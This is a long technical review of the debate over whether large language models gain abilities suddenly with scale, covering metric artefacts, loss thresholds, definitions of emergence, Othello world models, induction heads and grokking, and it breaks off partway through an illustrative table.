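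Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the models' accuracy on single tokens improves smoothly and that the metric distorts the curve. Their derivation begins with a scaling law. Let N be the number of parameters, and suppose that the average loss per token on some task falls as

ℓ(N) = (c/N)ᵃ

where a and c are positive constants. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability p that the model gives to the right token is

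p = e^(−ℓ(N))

The score of p³ for three-digit sums is a special case of the next step. If errors are independent, an answer of L tokens is completely right with probability

pᴸ = e^(−L·ℓ(N))

If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. That is about 0.11 when p is 0.80, 0.35 when p is 0.90, and 0.82 when p is 0.98. A gain of 18 percentage points on single tokens therefore produces a gain of 71 points on complete answers. The average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p) with L = 10, falls in proportion to the gain in p, from 2 to 1 to 0.2.

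The table applies these formulas to an invented family of models whose loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Average wrong tokens out of 10 | Complete answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 14% |
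| 100 billion | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 61% |

The last column stays near zero for the first two models and then climbs, even though nothing special happens to the models at any particular size. A short test makes the change look even more abrupt. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and a researcher could not tell it from a model with no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often have results from only a few large models, which leaves gaps in the steep part of the curve.

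Some object that jumps also occur on classification tests, such as multiple choice. These tests need a different argument because each answer is a single choice. A model gets a point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. Suppose the most probable wrong option stays at 0.30 while the correct one rises from 0.20 to 0.28 to 0.32 in successively larger models. The score on that question goes from 0 to 0 to 1, although the probability rose steadily. If the correct option overtakes the wrong ones on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps too.

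Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors in an answer are not independent, but report that treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves. The formula explains less if digits succeed and fail together, as they would if models that had learned to carry got every digit right and models that had not got most of them wrong. The score for complete answers would then stay closer to p than to pᴸ, and a jump in that score would reflect a jump in p.

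If the answer to a three-digit sum is three tokens long, the formula converts the addition scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent into values of p of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The first increase in model size was roughly a doubling, and the second was thirteenfold, or nearly four doublings. The score for complete answers rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling at first and 19 later, while the implied accuracy on single digits rose by about 19 points per doubling at first and 13 later. Progress therefore seems to speed up only when complete answers are scored. The most famous example of a jump is compatible with steady improvement, although this check is rough because one token can hold several digits and the errors may not be independent.

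### Tests on sums, benchmark scores and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, and the team scored the same outputs in two ways. When only a completely correct answer counted, the models showed a sudden jump on answers of four or five digits. They improved smoothly when the team measured token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

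The team also generated more test questions to measure very low scores. All the models beat chance, even when only fully correct answers counted, and scores fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as pᴸ implies. This is good evidence that the small models had some ability that earlier tests had missed. The evidence that progress was smooth all the way is thinner, because the team tested only four models, and none was between the second-largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, and the largest, which was 26 times its size.

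Outsiders had no access to the other models with reported jumps, so the team used published BIG-Bench results. It reasoned that if an ability itself appears suddenly, the jump should show up under every reasonable metric. It searched for jumps with an "emergence score", which divides the difference between the best and worst results by the typical difference between neighbouring model sizes. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, jumps appeared under only 4 of the 39. Two of those four, exact string match (which requires the whole answer to be right) and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases.

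Because LaMDA's outputs were available, Schaeffer and colleagues could also rescore them with a different metric. On tasks where LaMDA had shown jumps under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

The BIG-Bench counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Several of the 39 metrics are specialised, such as those for gender bias, and are unlikely to register a new skill. The 92 per cent figure also proves less the more often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics overall. Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer's team required an emergence score above 100. In their example, four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would have an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. They suggest that emergence scores from 20 to 100 might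 also count, but 8.5 is below that range too.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They knew of no reports of sudden new abilities in image models, so they trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the team counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score jumped at a certain size. They got similar curves from two other kinds of network by giving credit only when a network classified several handwritten characters or digits correctly at once. These experiments show that a metric alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

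Schaeffer and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They write that language models may well have emergent abilities, and claim only that some reported abilities appear to result from how researchers analysed the data. They also warn that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few would probably show a jump by chance.

### What partial credit measures

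A smooth performance curve is weak evidence that an ability improves gradually if the metric does not measure that ability. Berti and colleagues raise this problem for token edit distance. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, the answers 2724 and 9723 are both one edit away, but the first is wrong by 7,000 and the second by 1. Someone who needs the sum would not consider these answers equally good, and might have no use for either.

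Like token edit distance, the usual metric, exact match, does not measure how close a number is to the right one. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article by Stanford HAI, a research institute at his university, Schaeffer complained that exact-match metrics are "very harsh judges". The article explains that exact match treats an answer with one wrong digit the same as one that is wrong by a billion digits. Schaeffer's team chose token edit distance because it changes almost in proportion to the error rate per token. It is suitable for tracking whether a model is getting more tokens right, but a model can do that without learning to add. For example, it might learn to get the first and last digits right long before it can carry.

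*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the dispute is about both a metric's mathematical form and what it means for mastery of the task. The choice of metric therefore cannot be purely technical. Before asking whether the ability to add appears suddenly, researchers have to decide whether a model that gets three of four digits right can partly add or cannot add yet.

Berti and colleagues also question how Schaeffer and colleagues displayed their results. The plot that shows the small models beating chance has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a rise from 10 to 100 per cent takes up the same space as one from 0.1 to 1 per cent. For some answer lengths, accuracy rose from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent between the larger models, and Berti and colleagues think this should still be called a jump. They add that Schaeffer and colleagues judged the match between their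 formula and the data by eye, without a statistical test.

Some evidence for the threshold view has the same weakness. Berti and colleagues argue that jumps also appear under continuous metrics, citing Jacob Steinhardt's finding of a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation. The metric was BLEU, which compares sequences of words in the model's translation with those in a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU is neither continuous nor linear. It multiplies the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word translation scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. BLEU can therefore make steady improvement look like a jump, even though it gives partial credit.

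### A tipping point in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps that do not depend on a harsh metric. They trained three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies of each model throughout training and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

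On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar collection of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The turning point was about the same for all four, despite the differences in language and type of question.

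Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exam questions with continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct option stayed at the guessing level until the loss reached the same point. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. If each of the four options is correct equally often, a model that is always certain of option A has a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75 on every question. That is half the first model's average, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only a Brier score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and the models Du and colleagues tested did not get below it until they had passed the tipping point.

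The same reasoning weakens the finding that LaMDA's jumps disappear under the Brier score. Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the four tasks that Schaeffer's team plotted, but this estimate depends on a guess about how the team scaled the scores.

It also complicates the check by Wei and colleagues, in which the loss on correct answers fell before the scores improved. Du and colleagues note that a model can give a higher probability to both the correct option and the wrong ones. It might only have learned what sort of text follows such a question. On multiple-choice tasks, an early fall in the loss on the correct answer therefore does not prove that small models were getting better at choosing it.

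Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, with scores climbing gradually once the loss was below 2.2. The evidence comes from few models, and another 28 that they trained on less text stayed close to chance on the four sets. The value of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to models trained elsewhere. Still, of the replies to Schaeffer's team, this result is the hardest to attribute to the metric, because neither an all-or-nothing rule nor a step between right and wrong can explain a flat stretch in the average probability of the correct option.

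Later experiments found abrupt changes with other continuous measures. In one, described by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the training data, the model memorised almost none of their facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. They found sharp transitions as either this share or the model's size varied, and both were visible in the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that training runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes their random choices, can fall into separate clusters of strong and weak performers even under a continuous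 metric.

### What an average can hide

An overall score can also stay flat because changes on different questions cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 language models and sorted the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again.

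An invented example shows how this could produce a jump. Suppose that half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard. Five models of increasing size score 40, 50, 45, 60 and 75 per cent on the easy half, and 20, 10, 15, 25 and 40 per cent on the hard half. Their overall scores are 30, 30, 30, 42.5 and 57.5 per cent. The overall score stays flat across the first three models because the changes on the two halves cancel out, and it rises once both halves improve together.

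One MMLU question shows why larger models might at first do worse. It asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". The smaller models assigned this answer an average probability of 18 per cent, and assigned 29 per cent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the simpler question, without the negation. Until they also learn to handle the negation, getting better at physics makes them more likely to choose the wrong answer.

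Wu and Lo offer a known pattern called double descent as a possible explanation for performance on easy questions. As networks grow, they may begin to fit accidental features of their training data and do worse on new material, then improve again as they grow larger still. Wu and Lo's data do not test this explanation.

Their metric uses only the correct option's share of the probability given to the available options, which avoids the problem that Du and colleagues found in the Brier score. With this metric, the jump on a set of questions in Persian became a smooth improvement, but performance on MMLU and on a set of arithmetic problems still rose sharply.

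Wu and Lo found opposing trends to varying degrees on six sets of questions. However, they located each jump by eye and defined a question's difficulty by how models below the jump performed on it, so placing the jump elsewhere would sort the questions somewhat differently. If their account is right, small models do change in ways that the overall score conceals, as Schaeffer's team argued, but all-or-nothing scoring is not the cause, and the later rise can remain sharp under a continuous metric. Wu and Lo also used the two trends in smaller models to forecast the rise.

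Averaging over models instead of questions can have the opposite effect and hide a jump. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang analysed 5,755 models from two snapshots of a public leaderboard. They found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks, even though they used the usual scores rather than gentler ones. This suggests that dramatic jumps in a few famous models are not typical. But if one family of models jumps at 7 billion parameters and another at 30 billion, a curve fitted to both may rise gradually. Sun and Wang's analysis allows for differences between architectures, which may only partly solve this problem.

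### Whether a smooth metric would have helped anyone forecast the jump

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming," referring to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people across most intellectual tasks. That claim goes further than his team's evidence. The team showed that a harsh metric can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, and that this probably happened in some well-known cases, including arithmetic. But it found the smooth curves after the jumps had occurred, when it already had the large models' outputs.

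Someone forecasting the jump from smaller models would have had to choose the smooth metric in advance, extend its curve correctly to a larger model, and know how it translates into the score that matters to users. Wei and colleagues had a smooth measure for six tasks and still could not tell when the ordinary scores would rise. Even when the translation is known, the formula that explains the jump also magnifies small errors in the forecast. Suppose a developer predicts that a future model will get 95 per cent of tokens right, but it gets 98 per cent right. If answers are 50 tokens long and errors are independent, the developer expects 8 per cent of complete answers to be right, but the model gets 36 per cent right.

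Practical consequences can be sudden even when a smooth metric shows gradual improvement. A program that gets nine steps of a ten-step cyberattack right has not broken in, so an all-or-nothing score measures what matters to the victim. For a draft translation that a person will correct, partial credit is closer to what the user cares about. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best metric depends on human preferences, but knew of no studies that tested whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds.

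Supporters of the threshold view have established that some scores stay at chance over a wide range of scales, and that on MMLU a flat stretch followed by a rise remains under at least two continuous metrics. This does not show that such rises are unpredictable. Wei and colleagues' definition rules out only simple extrapolation from smaller models. That method failed when applied to a handful of models and a harsh score, but a better one might succeed. Du and colleagues' tipping point could help with forecasting, since a developer who knows the critical loss can use a scaling law to estimate which future model will reach it. But a developer learns the critical loss for a task only after some model has passed it, so this approach cannot forecast an ability that no model has yet shown.

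## The view that emergence should mean a new and simpler description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a system shows emergence when a few summary variables are enough to predict its behaviour, without tracking its small-scale details. On this view, an ability isn't emergent just because it is surprising or appears suddenly as models grow.

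### From molecules to fluids

The main example for this view is a fluid. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and describing it molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics replaces these numbers with bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, so engineers can predict a flow without knowing where any molecule is. Replacing many details with a few summary variables is called coarse-graining, and laws that use only the summary variables form an effective theory.

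The idea can be written as an equation. Let x be the full small-scale state of a system, F the rule that carries it one step forward in time, and c the coarse-graining, which turns x into a few numbers. An effective theory is a rule G such that

c(F(x)) ≈ G(c(x))

In words, summarising first and then predicting gives about the same answer as predicting in full detail and then summarising.

Suppose that each molecule in a box has a 10 per cent chance of crossing to the other half in the next second. If a share y of the molecules is in the left half, the share a second later will be about 0.9y + 0.1(1 − y). A share of 90 per cent becomes about 82 per cent, whichever molecules are on the left. The share "screens off" the details, as Krakauer and colleagues put it. If some molecules stuck to the walls, the forecast would also depend on where those molecules were.

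Under this definition, a sudden jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues mention a program that works only when it is complete. Its performance jumps when a programmer adds the last piece, but that jump is not emergence. Surprise is not a suitable test either, because it depends on what the observer happened to know.

### Five conditions and a higher standard of proof

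Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and expect at least some of them to hold wherever the word applies:

1. Scaling. Adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description. Double descent does not qualify, because simple regression shows it too. They are more impressed by unpublished work in which Guth and Ménard found that the statistical pattern of an image network's weights changed in kind at the peak of the double-descent curve.
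2. Criticality. The system changes rapidly at a critical point, as water does when it freezes, and the new state needs a new description. They doubt that language models fit, because temperature is a single number, while "scale" stands for billions of interdependent parameters or a huge body of text.
3. Compression. The system builds a compact internal summary of its data and uses it to do the task better.
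4. Novel bases. The system discovers a small set of building blocks that it can combine to represent many cases, much as an alphabet spells many words. Researchers know little about whether language models contain them.
5. Generalisation. What the system learned on one task lets it succeed at different ones. This is hard to establish when outsiders don't know the training data, but there is some evidence for it. Models trained on text have predicted how certain numerical systems would continue, without further training.

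The standard of proof is higher for systems that learn. Silicon and oxygen atoms follow simple rules, and together they form quartz, which produces a voltage when squeezed. Nobody designed or selected the atoms for that. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because complex behaviour comes out of simple parts. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb their structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts every parameter of a network individually, so a skill may be no more than what training on the data programmed into the network. In the extreme case, a network would have an internal variable for every regularity in the world its text describes, and no simpler description of the network would exist.

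Learning and evolution do not rule out emergence. Krakauer and colleagues accept flocking as an example. Each bird stays close to its neighbours without crowding them and matches their direction, and the flock steers round obstacles. But a claim of emergence in such a system has to identify both the local mechanism and the global property, and a test score shows only the global property. The rise in three-digit addition accuracy from 8 to 80 per cent is therefore not evidence for or against emergence until someone finds out how the larger model adds.

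### The board inside an Othello network

Krakauer and colleagues discuss one network that may meet the compression condition. It plays Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board in which each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. They then trained a copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent when tested, which rules out simple memorisation.

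Othello suits the test because an exact coarse-graining exists. The legal moves depend only on the current board and whose turn it is, so anyone who knows these can ignore the order of the earlier moves. The network could have learned this summary or relied instead on many correlations between moves.

Li and colleagues looked for the board with a probe, a small second network trained to extract information from the first network's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent when the first network was untrained. However, a probe can pick up information that a network never uses. The team therefore changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, then checked whether the predicted moves suited the new board. Judged against that board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors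 before the change and 0.12 after it. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the representation was simpler than it had looked. The network labels each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a probe that only takes weighted sums correctly classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 75 per cent using black and white labels. The researchers could also flip a disc by adding a fixed pattern to the network's activity, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

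Krakauer and colleagues say there is only "weak" evidence that the board representation causes the network's predictions. That seems too harsh for the network trained on random games, since two teams changed the representation by different methods and the predictions changed accordingly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven other language models trained on Othello learned very similar board features, so the representation is not unique to one network.

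They also have a stronger reservation, based on a finding that the internal model may be a large "bag of heuristics" and less compact than the original papers implied. For example, if a player has just moved to square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule works only for that corner of the board and is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) likewise reports that many neurons follow compact logical rules, while other computation is spread more widely.

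The board also doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network had often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Changing the network's internal board still altered its predictions in these positions, so it probably uses both the board and some shortcut. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, which tries to define such internal models, treats an approximate match like this as evidence for a model that explains only part of the behaviour.

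The results were worse for a version that Li and colleagues trained on about 110,000 championship games. It chose illegal moves 5 per cent of the time, and the probe misread at least 9 per cent of squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a more direct test by Vafa and colleagues. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should then predict the same moves. The championship network accepted a move after one sequence but rejected it after the other. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. This network had not learned a summary of the game that made the order of moves irrelevant.

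The random-game network therefore comes close to meeting the compression condition, but the championship network does not. The two had the same design, so the difference came from their training data. The board representation was unplanned, but these experiments do not show whether it appeared abruptly, because they did not include networks of increasing size. A network can be a good candidate for emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense without evidence of an abrupt change.

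### Emergence as something nobody can derive

Vladimír Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, proposes almost the opposite test in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* He holds that a trained network's abilities are emergent because nobody can derive them from its parts. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but nobody could work out what the network can do from a full description of every neuron.

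Havlík borrows an idea from the philosopher Mark Bedau, who studied cellular automata. These are grids of cells in which each cell changes according to a fixed rule about its neighbours. Even when the rule is simple, you often have to run all thousand steps to find the pattern after a thousand steps. Bedau called such patterns "weakly emergent". Havlík thinks developers likewise can learn what abilities training will produce only by carrying it out. He cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion affected the outcome as much as choosing all the weights afresh.

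In *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, Kim (2024) distinguishes strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts, from weak emergence, in which the parts and their interactions produce all of the whole's effects. Kim classes a network's ability to make predictions as weakly emergent, like a building's ability to give shelter, which no single brick has. She warns that unless emergence is understood in the weak sense, talk of it leads people to credit software with a mind of its own.

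Havlík and Kim agree that no mysterious force is at work and that a trained network is deterministic once its random settings are fixed. But Kim thinks the parts and their rules explain the ability completely, even if the explanation is too long for anyone to follow. Havlík rejects this and points out that philosophers still dispute whether even the laws of heat follow from the behaviour of molecules alone.

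If nobody can derive any ability of a large network from its neurons, every ability is emergent by Havlík's test, including those that developers trained for and correctly forecast. McKenzie's definition is just as broad, since no single neuron can translate a sentence. Krakauer and colleagues' test is narrower because it requires a workable description at the higher level. Heat passes both this test and Havlík's, because physicists found simple laws for it before they could connect them to molecules. A network that nobody could describe simply at any level would pass Havlík's test but not Krakauer and colleagues'.

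### One ability behind many

Havlík quotes and rejects the argument of Lu and colleagues (2024) that most supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, combined with the model's memory and its knowledge of language. On this account, a larger model's scores rise on many tests at once because it gets better at picking up a task from its prompt, not because it acquires dozens of separate skills. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions need no worked examples, but Lu and colleagues think this fine-tuning leads the models to use the same ability implicitly.

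Havlík replies that a prompt is just input. Inside the network, nothing separates the numbers that encode a worked example from those that encode the question, so whatever the network does with them is its own ability. This is a fair answer to the objection that examples in the prompt make an ability illusory, but it does not address the claim that a single ability, in-context learning, lies behind many test results. If that claim is right, there are fewer surprises to explain, although in-context learning was itself unplanned.

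Lu and colleagues' account might even support the case for emergence, defined as a simpler description. If a measure of in-context learning predicted a model's scores on many unrelated tests, it would be a useful summary variable. Krakauer and colleagues do not accept evidence from behaviour alone, so researchers would still have to find the mechanism inside the network.

Developers have a practical objection to reserving the word for such cases. Before releasing a model, they need to know whether it can do something dangerous that nobody expected. A model that can break into a company's network is just as dangerous if its skill is a collection of heuristics. Developers need a word for abilities that surprise them, but they can use "unforecast" even if "emergent" keeps the meaning physicists give it. A simpler description is useful for a different reason, because it can help people control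 a model. Nanda and colleagues could change the Othello network's moves by adding a single vector to its activations because they knew how it represented the board.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is capable, but nobody calls it intelligent, because it cannot adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. In their account, intelligence is the ability to do "more with less", that is, to solve many problems with a few compact ideas and little effort. Their example is the inverse-square law, under which a force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Scientists first used it for gravity and then applied it to electricity and sound. They argue that language models have at best shown emergent capability.

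They point to the large amounts of energy models use, and to Anthropic's finding of "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. The finding about complexity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gas is also massively complex at the level of its molecules. The test is whether a simple description exists at a higher level, and researchers may not have found one yet for these models.

Krakauer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned associations between symbols. Both developed a similar pattern of brain activity through trial and error, but people could form it within minutes if someone explained the task. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has shown this in a language model. In-context learning is an obvious candidate, since an instruction can immediately change what a model does, but there is no evidence yet that the instruction also produces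 a simple internal structure like the one practice produces.

In 2026, language models solved hard problems in mathematics and abstract reasoning. This does not contradict Krakauer and colleagues, who expected many of the models' capabilities to exceed people's, as those of calculators did long ago. But success at abstract puzzles weakens the comparison with calculators, because the solver has to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. This success is weaker evidence if the developers trained the model on many similar puzzles.

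The results do not test the claim about economy. Suppose two systems each solve 90 of 100 problems, one by reusing five ideas and the other with a separate trick for each problem. Only the first does more with less, but their scores are the same. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure the training and energy each system needed and check whether it used the same internal mechanism for problems in different fields. A short proof would not be enough, because a system can find one through a very long search. Krakauer and colleagues do not say how economical a system must be to count as intelligent, so even these measurements could not show whether a system is intelligent until someone proposed a threshold.

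## What changes inside a network when an ability appears

Test scores alone often cannot show whether a model gained an ability suddenly or gradually, so researchers save copies of the network during training and compare their internal workings. One early study found that a mechanism formed within a short stretch of training and the network's behaviour changed with it. Another early study found a mechanism that grew for thousands of steps before any test could detect it.

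### Induction heads

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. These layers contain attention heads, the parts that decide which earlier tokens influence the current prediction. An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence the text has already contained. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Here an induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next word. It needs help from another head in an earlier layer:

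1. The earlier head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The word "sat" now carries the information that it followed "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for a token whose record matches "cat". It finds "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

Once the text continues with "sat", the same steps favour "on", then "the", then "mat". The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised.

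"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much each model benefited from earlier text, it compared the model's loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Because loss is logarithmic, a difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for the large models was 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training.

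The change was big enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve, whereas learning arithmetic would hardly affect it. It also made some predictions worse. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, a model became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. But it became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", as an induction head would, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

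A transformer with one layer cannot normally form an induction head, because the mechanism needs one head to use another's output. One-layer models also showed no jump in how much they benefited from earlier text. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single head could use both a token and the one before it, one-layer models began to benefit from earlier text, and deeper models did so sooner than before. The team also removed heads from small trained models. In models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit from earlier text. The team did not remove heads from the largest models, and for some of these it had only about 15 saved copies. The evidence for the largest models is mainly that induction heads and the jump appeared at about the same time, and a shared cause, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced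 both.

Later experiments on small networks tied induction heads more closely to in-context learning. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a transformer had to choose the correct label from two in its prompt. It first learned to choose between them at random. Then its loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction heads formed, and it got 99.99 per cent of answers right. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a similar network to 19 adjustable quantities, three of which make up the induction head. When only those three could change, training followed a very similar course and was slightly faster.

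These results are about abrupt changes during training, which are separate from abrupt changes as models grow. The benefit that Olsson and colleagues measured was about the same in models of very different sizes, whereas larger GPT-3 models were mostly better at doing tasks from examples in the prompt. Induction heads may contribute to that ability, since some of them match similar words as well as identical ones, but the timing of the bump cannot explain why larger models do better.

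### Progress that no test could detect

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. In one experiment, a network saw half the entries in a division table for a "clock" with 97 hours. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps, but it barely improved on the unseen entries until 100,000 steps and came close to a perfect score on them only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed success "grokking". It typically happened when the network had barely enough examples to work out the rule. With more examples, the delay between learning the seen entries and the unseen ones was shorter.

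In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied the delay between a network memorising its training examples and getting new ones right. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. Its training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, which it soon memorised. It began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

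The team worked out the finished network's method from its parameters. The network represents each number as a turn around a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two turns. A turn of 120/113 ends in the same place as one of 7/113, so the wrapping takes care of itself. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to be added and k is a whole number. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, however, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the correct answer does best on all of them. When the researchers removed these five components, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others instead, it improved slightly.

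Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for it in earlier copies of the network. They measured the loss with only the five components in place, and again with only those components removed. Both measures changed continuously well before test accuracy jumped. They divide the training into three periods. The network first memorised the examples. The circular method then grew while the memorised answers still dominated the output. Finally, weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step, removed what the network had memorised. Test accuracy jumped in this last period, when the method was already in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that had been drowning out the general method.

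A smoother metric like those Schaeffer and colleagues used would not have revealed this progress, because the loss on unseen sums also stayed high until late in training. The researchers had to look inside the network, and they could define their internal measures only after they had worked out how the trained network added.

Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their networks without weight decay or similar regularisation, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run that took a million steps. The delay also depends on the training setup. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. They attribute it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss vary with the overall size of a network's parameters. Induction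 heads differ from grokking because the training loss drops as they form, whereas in grokking it is already very low when test performance jumps.

### How many small jumps can make a smooth curve

If single skills do appear abruptly, the smooth fall in pretraining loss needs an explanation. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and facts, called "quanta". A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first.

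Suppose a model learns a skill after training on 1,000 tokens that require it, and the skill then cuts the loss by 2 on every such token.

| Invented skill | Share of tokens that need it | Training tokens before the model learns it | Fall in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a quotation mark | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.02 |
| Continuing a numbered list | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.002 |
| Converting ounces to grams | 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 0.00002 |
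| Finding the last rhyme of a limerick | 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 0.000002 |

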